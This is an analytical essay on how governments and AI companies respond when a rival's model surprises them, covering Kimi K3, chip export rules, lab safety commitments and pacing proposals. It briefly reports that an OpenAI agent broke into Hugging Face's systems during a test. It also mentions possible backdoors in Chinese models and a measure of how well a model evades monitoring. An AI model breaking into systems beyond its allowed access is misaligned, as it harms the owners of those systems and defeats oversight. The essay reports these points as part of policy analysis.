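The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would also explain K3's weak cyber scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them. The scores fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because an ordinary lag of a few months would produce much the same results. GLM-5.2 also failed to produce a full exploit.

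Moonshot most likely used some distillation but did not depend on it for most of K3's ability. thezvi thinks so, and the researcher Gavin Leech guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. He attributed much more to tuning for tests and cheating on them. As with R1, any help from distillation makes K3 weaker evidence that its developer could take the lead. The obvious remedy for distillation would be to stop suspicious accounts from harvesting Claude's answers, which banning Americans from using K3 would not do.

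### The November rule on overseas computing power

The accusation about chips in Thailand pointed to a gap in the export controls that officials could still close. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export-control agency announced a rule against this. The rule was meant to stop companies from using overseas data centres to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026), which did not mention K3.

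According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries under American restrictions. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across linked sites. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

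The rule took effect on 19 November, 17 weeks after Kratsios's accusation. A long public warning can give companies time to stock up, as Chinese buyers did with the H20. This rule limits that advantage, because data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

The rule is a better response to K3 than a ban on the model would have been. It cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded, but it may slow the training of later models. It is worthwhile even if Moonshot did nothing wrong, as long as other Chinese companies can rent such chips. The government can also revise it, since it is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. But it will burden data centres in five countries, including some that have no Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims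 about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

The rule's authorship also raised doubts. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

### Whether to restrict the models themselves

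Supporters of restrictions point to possible backdoors in Chinese models, hidden weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. Axios reports that American companies increasingly use these models because they are cheaper. Its sources described efforts to discourage this without a ban, through procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on the companies. One source also described a push for better American open models.

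The growing use of these models may be a reason not to wait, because each month of use could make them harder to remove. The argument is strongest for power grids and government systems, where a hidden flaw could do great harm and replacing software is slow. It is weaker for a company that can switch models by changing a few settings.

Opponents argue that a general ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using the models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) adds that a ban would harm talks with Beijing on AI safety. Li's *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media already saw the accusations against Moonshot as part of an American effort to contain China. Open models can also help defenders. That July, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI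 models, during a test, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a ban, though Brockman said he had not discussed one with the administration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, and his company has an interest in selling chips to whoever runs the models.

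The evidence from July supports keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems, but not a general ban. K3's public scores did not show a hidden weakness, and the joint test did not check for one. A ban on American use would also not reduce the danger the test found, because an attacker abroad could still download K3.

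## What AI companies have promised to do if a competitor pulls ahead

Governments had to work out a response to Kimi K3 after people were already using it. AI companies can face the same problem when a competitor surprises them, and some have written down in advance what they would do. Such a *pre-commitment* specifies what evidence will lead to what response. It helps only if someone can tell when that evidence has appeared and the company can't quietly drop the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

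### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

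Under this promise, a rival's progress is a reason to slow down, which is the opposite of preemption. But the trigger is harder to apply than its numerical threshold makes it seem. Someone has to estimate the rival's chance of success and judge its values, and the clause implies that this would be OpenAI. OpenAI would have a lot to lose by finding that the condition had been met, so the clause gives it an incentive to underrate its rivals.

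The response is also all or nothing. If OpenAI gave a rival a 40% chance of success and then saw a result twice as likely from a rival that will succeed as from one that won't, it should raise its estimate to 57%. That one result could oblige OpenAI to stop competing, which would be very hard to undo.

OpenAI left its Charter's promise to step aside out of the new principles it published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise still applies.

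### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to do four things:

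- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership approves or rejects recommendations on safe deployment, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

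The first condition is a promise to test before acting, and the second lets outsiders object. But OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition is met, and it benefits if the answer is yes. For example, in Kimi K3's first week, someone who looked only at the rankings could have argued that a Chinese company had released a model as strong as OpenAI's best with much weaker safeguards. The joint British and American test then showed that K3 was a much less dangerous attacker than OpenAI's best.

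An invented example shows why a company might prefer not to wait for such a test. Suppose relaxing its safeguards would earn the company 10. If the rival's system is as dangerous as the company's own, relaxing them adds only 5 to the expected harm, because attackers can already use the rival's system. If the rival's system is less dangerous, relaxing them adds 30. Counting everyone's gains and losses, relaxing the safeguards is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival's system is as dangerous as the company's is above 0.8.

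However, the company bears only part of the harm. The table assumes that it bears a tenth and that the probability is 0.5. It uses the test from the earlier invented example, which catches 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 20% of the time.

| | Average gain to the company | Average gain to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Relax at once | 8.25 | −7.5 |
| Test first, and relax only after an alarm | 5.0 | 0.25 |

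The company loses about 3.3 by testing, even if the test is free and instant, because the clause stops it from ignoring a reassuring result. It therefore does best to avoid testing and claim the public scores as confirmation. With these figures, it would prefer to test first only if it bore more than about 37% of the harm. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation could raise its share, but probably not that far for a catastrophe.

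OpenAI's fourth condition should keep two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it too depends on judging the rival's safeguards accurately. For example, two companies might both start with safeguards at 100 on some scale. If each underrates the other's safeguards by 10 points and sets its own 5 points above that estimate, the first company drops to 95, the second to 90, and the first again to 85, while each believes it is the more careful one.

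### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its replacement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, regardless of what competitors did (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. This gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its own models had not reached the next level, but no reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

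Anthropic's promise was always conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for replacing it, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic did so in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who assessed Kimi K3 as "thezvi", objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

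Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

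| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
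| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead | None, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover |

A capability surprise is most likely to produce the situation in the last row, which the policy leaves to judgement. A surprise could also cancel the commitment in the first row, because Anthropic has to hold back only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and doubt is enough to release it. For example, "clear evidence" might mean being at least 90% sure. If Anthropic were exactly 90% sure, a single public score that is twice as likely if a competitor is close as if none is would lower that to 82%, and the commitment would not take effect.

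Anthropic's policy makes it harder to act on that doubt alone. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the company's risk reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve too. If the company also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision.

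These safeguards are stronger than those in OpenAI's clause, because more people have to agree and Anthropic has to show its reasoning. But outside review is required only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, so the board may decide before they respond.

Anthropic can change the policy with the approval of its board, which must consult the trust. It doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them changed the threshold for automated AI research, which determines when a model counts as highly capable. Under the July wording, a model meets the threshold only if AI makes progress much faster than it would be without AI and overall progress also speeds up.

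In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Under the July wording, this finding would not meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, since steady progress is less alarming than runaway progress, but the new wording shows how much a company can alter a promise by redefining one term.

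### The case against holding back alone

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

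A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used rough numbers to illustrate the argument against stopping alone. In this example, there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance that things go well is 67% if it stays in the race and 60% if it drops out.

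But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others more reckless. If they hurry because of it and their chance of a good outcome falls from 60% to 50%, the overall chance is 60% with or without Anthropic, so the advantage disappears. Each company can also believe that it is the 80% one, and they would then all keep going for the same reason even though they can't all be right.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

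The companies have a good argument against a long pause by one developer, but it is weaker against short pauses, which companies have proved able to withstand. It also doesn't justify relaxing safeguards based on a guess about a rival, because a company can keep racing while it checks whether the rival is as close as it looks.

### What Anthropic's November delay bought

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he may extend both, and that the 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the industry. He said the company delayed pretraining because it had decided that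 its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (training a model to behave as intended), not because of a safety incident.

OpenAI has also paused training. Sam Altman said the company had to stop training models for a time after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its top models, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

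Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimate of the effect as two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

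The group estimates that the 14-day wait would do more, because it applies to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain, are that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks.

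Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. The next model may well come out six weeks late, which matters to customers, while the research that leads to later models loses only a few days. If so, Anthropic has given up little of its long-term position, but for the same reason the delay can gain only limited time.

The delay was also meant to improve security. Amodei said it had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Better protection against theft is useful even if the delay does not postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so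 investors do not seem to have thought it was giving up its lead.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's agreement in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices offers a better check. In the race model where companies stop because they see a rival stop, a pause that nobody can verify would not slow the others.

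### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

The companies' objection to acting alone would be much weaker if they all accepted the same limit. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure this eight days earlier.

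Pachocki's measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

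Under the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a first limit until its ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The trigger is the company's own score, so it could apply the rule without guessing how far a rival had got. The score is also available before the later stages of training begin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the score as one measure among several and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting computing power, because companies keep learning to do more with the same chips.

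The companies would have to agree quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below its current loss in less than four months, instead of the more than two years it would have taken at the old pace.

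Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The main problem is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures that Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's own index of capability:

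| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four models by loss, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift its model's loss by changing the training or the test format. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". But Kaplan restates Pachocki's proposal as basing the limits on loss "and other measurements", so these objections apply mostly to using loss alone. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much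 AI is speeding up AI research.

Each company also measures loss on its own code. Kaplan notes that, as a result, only the trends can be compared across companies, not the levels. So a company could see that a rival was speeding up, but not whether the rival had passed the common limit. An outside tester could make the levels comparable by testing every model on the same private set of new code, if the companies gave it access to their models straight after pretraining.

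According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without such checks, a company that suspected a rival of crossing the limit would have the same reason to act on weak evidence as a company that wanted to relax its safeguards under OpenAI's 2025 clause.

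## Proposed rules for governments

Governments can make AI companies accept outside checks, but they also need rules for their own behaviour when a rival surprises them. A useful rule specifies what evidence officials need, what they should do first, what they should do if the evidence stays unclear, and when the measure ends. Most proposals cover the first two points much more clearly than the last two.

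### Building capacity before deciding

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on strict AI rules while quickly building the ability to make good ones. First, companies would publish their safety policies, report more sensitive details to a government agency, and later accept independent audits. The burden would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finished, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law, and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

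Winter and Bullock prefer rules that an agency can update quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had trained the base model for R1 for less than $6 million, so the bill would have missed it. Correcting the figure would have required a new law, which is a slow process. Congress, for example, passed only 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock also oppose cancelling state AI laws before a federal framework exists to replace them, because Congress would be unlikely to reverse the decision.

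Winter and Bullock's argument about spending is weaker. They say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify the cost. Like Cheney's one percent rule, this gives officials no way to choose between measures. Even if money is plentiful, experts are scarce, and a hundred measures that each have a 5% chance of helping would compete for them. Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important part of building capacity.

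Critics who want strict rules now think the strategy does too little, though Bullock replies that they should still prefer it to the status quo. Others worry that an agency able to change its rules quickly will leave out the public. Winter and Bullock take the danger of government abuse most seriously, so they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals.

A reader of Bullock's shorter version of the essay identified a more basic difficulty in deciding when to use the new powers. Winter and Bullock would wait until it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but after a capability surprise, officials have to choose while very little is clear.

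### Signposts and triggers

Policy planners often choose *signposts*, the indicators they will watch, and *triggers*, the levels at which they must act or reconsider. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, suggests two triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

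Whether the second trigger has been met depends heavily on how it is measured. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading companies say AI writes a large majority of the code for the next generation of models. An official who counted code would therefore conclude that the trigger had already been met. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help suggests that it has not. If AI did half the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would be exactly twice as fast, so "nearly twice" implies that AI does just under half the research.

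A trigger for government action needs an agreed measurement and someone to do the measuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds both missing from a framework that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI described how federal rules would override state ones in far more detail than how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or assess companies.

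Governments could limit the risk itself, which would avoid having to choose an indicator. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours this approach, with independent assessors enforcing a limit on existential risk, such as less than 1% a month. Even if companies kept to that limit, the risk could add up to about 11% over a year. Assessors would also have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk of something that has never happened. The group admits that the approach needs more preparation than the alternatives and may be hard to carry out well.

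The RAND triggers lead only to a reassessment, which is a sensible response to weak evidence. But Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society by the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, including private benchmarks and how long AI agents can work unaided.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a much more forceful response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would protect themselves by sabotaging the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually bomb data centres. The fear of sabotage is supposed to deter states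 from seeking dominance in the first place.

A mistaken cyberattack would usually do less harm than a mistaken war, because the victim could restart the training run. But states cannot easily tell when a rival has crossed the threshold for an attack, because from outside, a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary training of the next commercial model. Counting a rival's chips is not a reliable test either, since DeepSeek's efficient training of V3 showed that a capable model can be trained with fewer chips than expected.

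Suppose a state watches 20 large training runs a year, and each has a 1% chance of being a dangerous bid for dominance. Its spies recognise 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary ones. The spies would raise about 1.2 alarms a year, and about 85% of those would be false. If the state attacked after every alarm, it would make about one mistaken attack a year. Even if the spies halved their rate of false flags, nearly three quarters of the alarms would still be false.

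Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can reply that an alarm should first lead to a demand for inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency between rivals, and the threat of sabotage might persuade a state to accept inspectors. Using the threat this way is better than attacking automatically. But covert sabotage is a poor deterrent by itself, because the victim may blame a software fault and have no reason to change course, or learn who was responsible and retaliate.

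### Amodei's legislative plan

Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 concerns a government's power over its own leading companies. In June, Amodei explained that he had thought detailed laws risky in 2023 and 2024 because Anthropic could foresee dangers such as biological weapons, but not exactly what form they would take or how best to test for them. By then he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

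The November plan has five parts, which Parekh (2026), a technology analyst, summarises in more detail:

- companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally
- government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and the government can block its release or training
- outside evaluators work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do
- companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one
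- an agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security

Parekh observes that the second and fifth parts together come close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that the government cannot block a model arbitrarily or in secret.

The proposed waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. It is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development before people can respond, and it would apply without proof that the new model is dangerous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days.

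The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts improving itself. If each generation were delayed by 60 days and all research stopped during those days, the total delay would be 360 days instead of 126. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The wait might still give testers time to find a serious fault, but it would not add a full year.

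The delay could also be hard to maintain after a capability surprise. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A delay of 126 days would use up about a third of a 12-month lead, or two thirds of a 6-month one, if Chinese companies did not slow down too. A strong Chinese release would therefore bring immediate calls to suspend the delay. The law should specify in advance what evidence would justify a suspension, and public rankings alone should not be enough.

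Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown is inadequate because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, the group would restart research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead of China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both approaches therefore require good estimates of China's progress.

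### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's plan. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Compliance costs of $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million.

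The plan partly addresses this because it applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would likewise cover models capable of causing a catastrophe and use revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. A business that adapts a small model for its own office should fall outside both. However, VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones people can download and modify, so leaving them out has a drawback.

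Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, used his September essay to ask everyone to slow down. An equal slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead. But the November plan would give the government the power to block models, and its waiting period would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who sets the capability levels and who licenses the testers.

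### Comparing the proposals

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that if tests find dangerous capabilities in a model, its developer should pause and other developers should pause related work. They would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

| Proposal | Evidence required | First step | If the evidence stays unclear | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical Optionality | None to prepare, a clear need for strict rules | Reporting, hiring, whistleblower protection | Keep preparing | No fixed date |
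| RAND triggers | An indicator passes a chosen level | Reassess plans | Keep monitoring | No fixed date |
| Threatened sabotage | Signs that a rival is seeking dominance | Spying, then covert cyberattacks | No clear rule | When the rival stops |
| Amodei's wait | A new model is much more capable | Keep it out of research on the next model | Wait anyway | After 60 to 90 days |
| Lifland's pause | Today's risks are enough | Pause research and negotiate | Stay paused during talks | With a deal, or if talks fail |
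| *Coordinated Pausing* | Tests find dangerous capabilities | Pause the model and related work | Stay paused | When developers meet safety thresholds |

The sabotage proposal is the only one in the table triggered mainly by a rival's progress, and it is also the most dangerous to get wrong. The other proposals provide parts of a better response, but the government would first need a way to test the rival's AI.

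### What government testers can learn

CAISI and the UK's AISI can learn most from a model whose weights they can download. They can run it for as long as they like, give it different tools, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and measure what it costs to run. If they can use it only through the developer's service, they have to work within that company's limits, which restricted their first tests of Kimi K3.

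Neither kind of access shows where the developer got its chips, or whether it has a better model that it hasn't released. Suppose a rival's best public model trails the best American public model by five months, but the rival also has a private model that is three months ahead of its public one. The rival is then only two months behind the American public model. American companies hold models back too, so the gap between the two sides' best private models could be larger or smaller than five months. Testers can learn about unreleased American models if companies show them models before release, as some already do. This knowledge is an underrated benefit of Winter and Bullock's reporting rules, because a government can't tell how close a rival is without knowing what its own companies have.

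Officials have only indirect evidence about the rival's private models, such as reports from spies and the pace of past releases, and another month of study is unlikely to settle how capable those models are.

The testing bodies also need more secure support. Winter and Bullock note that AISI has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they want Congress to establish CAISI in law with a larger budget and a broader role. Sarma and colleagues recommend replacing test questions continually, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. Testers who start writing new questions only after a surprise will take longer to assess it.

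### A staged procedure

Parts of these proposals fit together into a procedure that a government could adopt before the next surprise. The time limits below are illustrative.

1. **Within three days, take a reversible step.** Officials tighten security or briefly hold the most relevant exports. They also start preparing stronger measures and write down what evidence would end the hold.
2. **Test the rival's model by a deadline.** Testers report first results after one week and fuller ones after four.
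3. **Get independent confirmation before doing anything irreversible.** The second source must not share the first one's likely errors, as in the two-sensor rule for missile warnings.
4. **Set an end date.** Every measure expires after 90 days unless officials renew it and publish their reasons.

The four-week deadline suits the invented example after good public scores have raised to 46% the probability that the rival is close. The test is then worth a wait of about three weeks without a hold, or about five weeks with the hold described earlier, which halves the weekly loss from waiting.

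If the test gives no clear answer by the deadline, officials know little more than they did at the start, so they should do what they would have done if no test had been possible. At the original probability of 0.3, they should take a measure that would lose 20 if the rival turned out to be behind, but drop one that is harder to undo and would lose 40.

The same two measures show why the third step applies only to measures that can't be reversed. Suppose the first test has raised an alarm, and officials can run a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

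| Loss if the measure proves unnecessary | Expected loss with one test | Expected loss with two tests | Longest wait worthwhile for the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 5 days |
| 40 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 2.6 weeks |

These losses leave out the time the tests take, which the last column takes into account.

An end date also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose the loss of 20 from an unnecessary measure builds up evenly over a year. If officials discover their mistake and cancel the measure after three months, they lose only 5, and the switching point falls from 29% to 9%. This works only if they do cancel it, and they may not. Congress, for example, made most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions permanent. Whoever wants to renew the measure should therefore have to justify it.

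### Rivals who exploit the thresholds

A rival that knows the trigger can try to stay just below it. For example, a company could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its score for predicting ordinary text would suffer (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Companies can also improve in ways a threshold doesn't cover. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies held back by a limit on pretraining could use the delay to find better training methods.

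A rival might also want to cause alarm. Khrushchev gained from exaggerating the Soviet missile force, and a company that inflates its benchmark scores could provoke another country's government into restrictions that hurt that country's own industry.

The best defence is to publish the procedure but keep the test questions secret, and to use several measures that are hard to manipulate all at once. With the questions secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials applied their own rule fairly, but a second government's testers could check the results without making the questions public.

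If publishing a model's weights leads only to tests and then restrictions, Chinese companies have a reason to stop publishing them, which would deprive American testers of their best source of evidence. A reassuring test result should therefore end the hold at once, so that companies can also benefit from cooperating with testers.

### Leaders who ignore the rule

The objection with the most historical support is that a president who wants to act will not wait four more weeks for testing just because a procedure calls for it. Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb in seven minutes, and Bush did not ask for a new estimate after inspectors had undermined the case against Iraq.

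Putting the procedure in law would help only partly. Another reader of Bullock's essay pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, at will. An agency would struggle to hold the president to a rule if the president can dismiss its leaders. Passing such a law would also be difficult. VandeHei and Allen reported in December that the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but that eleven weeks of public appeals had produced no new laws.

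The procedure can still be useful if leaders sometimes break it. In the original example, the test lowers the expected loss by 9.7. If leaders skipped the test half the time and acted at once, it would still lower the loss by about 4.9 on average. The benefit would be smaller if they skipped it mainly when the evidence was weakest. Automatic expiry is harder to evade than a duty to wait, because the measure ends if a leader does nothing. Requiring leaders to publish their reasons for skipping a test would also give Congress and the press something specific to question.

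### Surprises that do not fit

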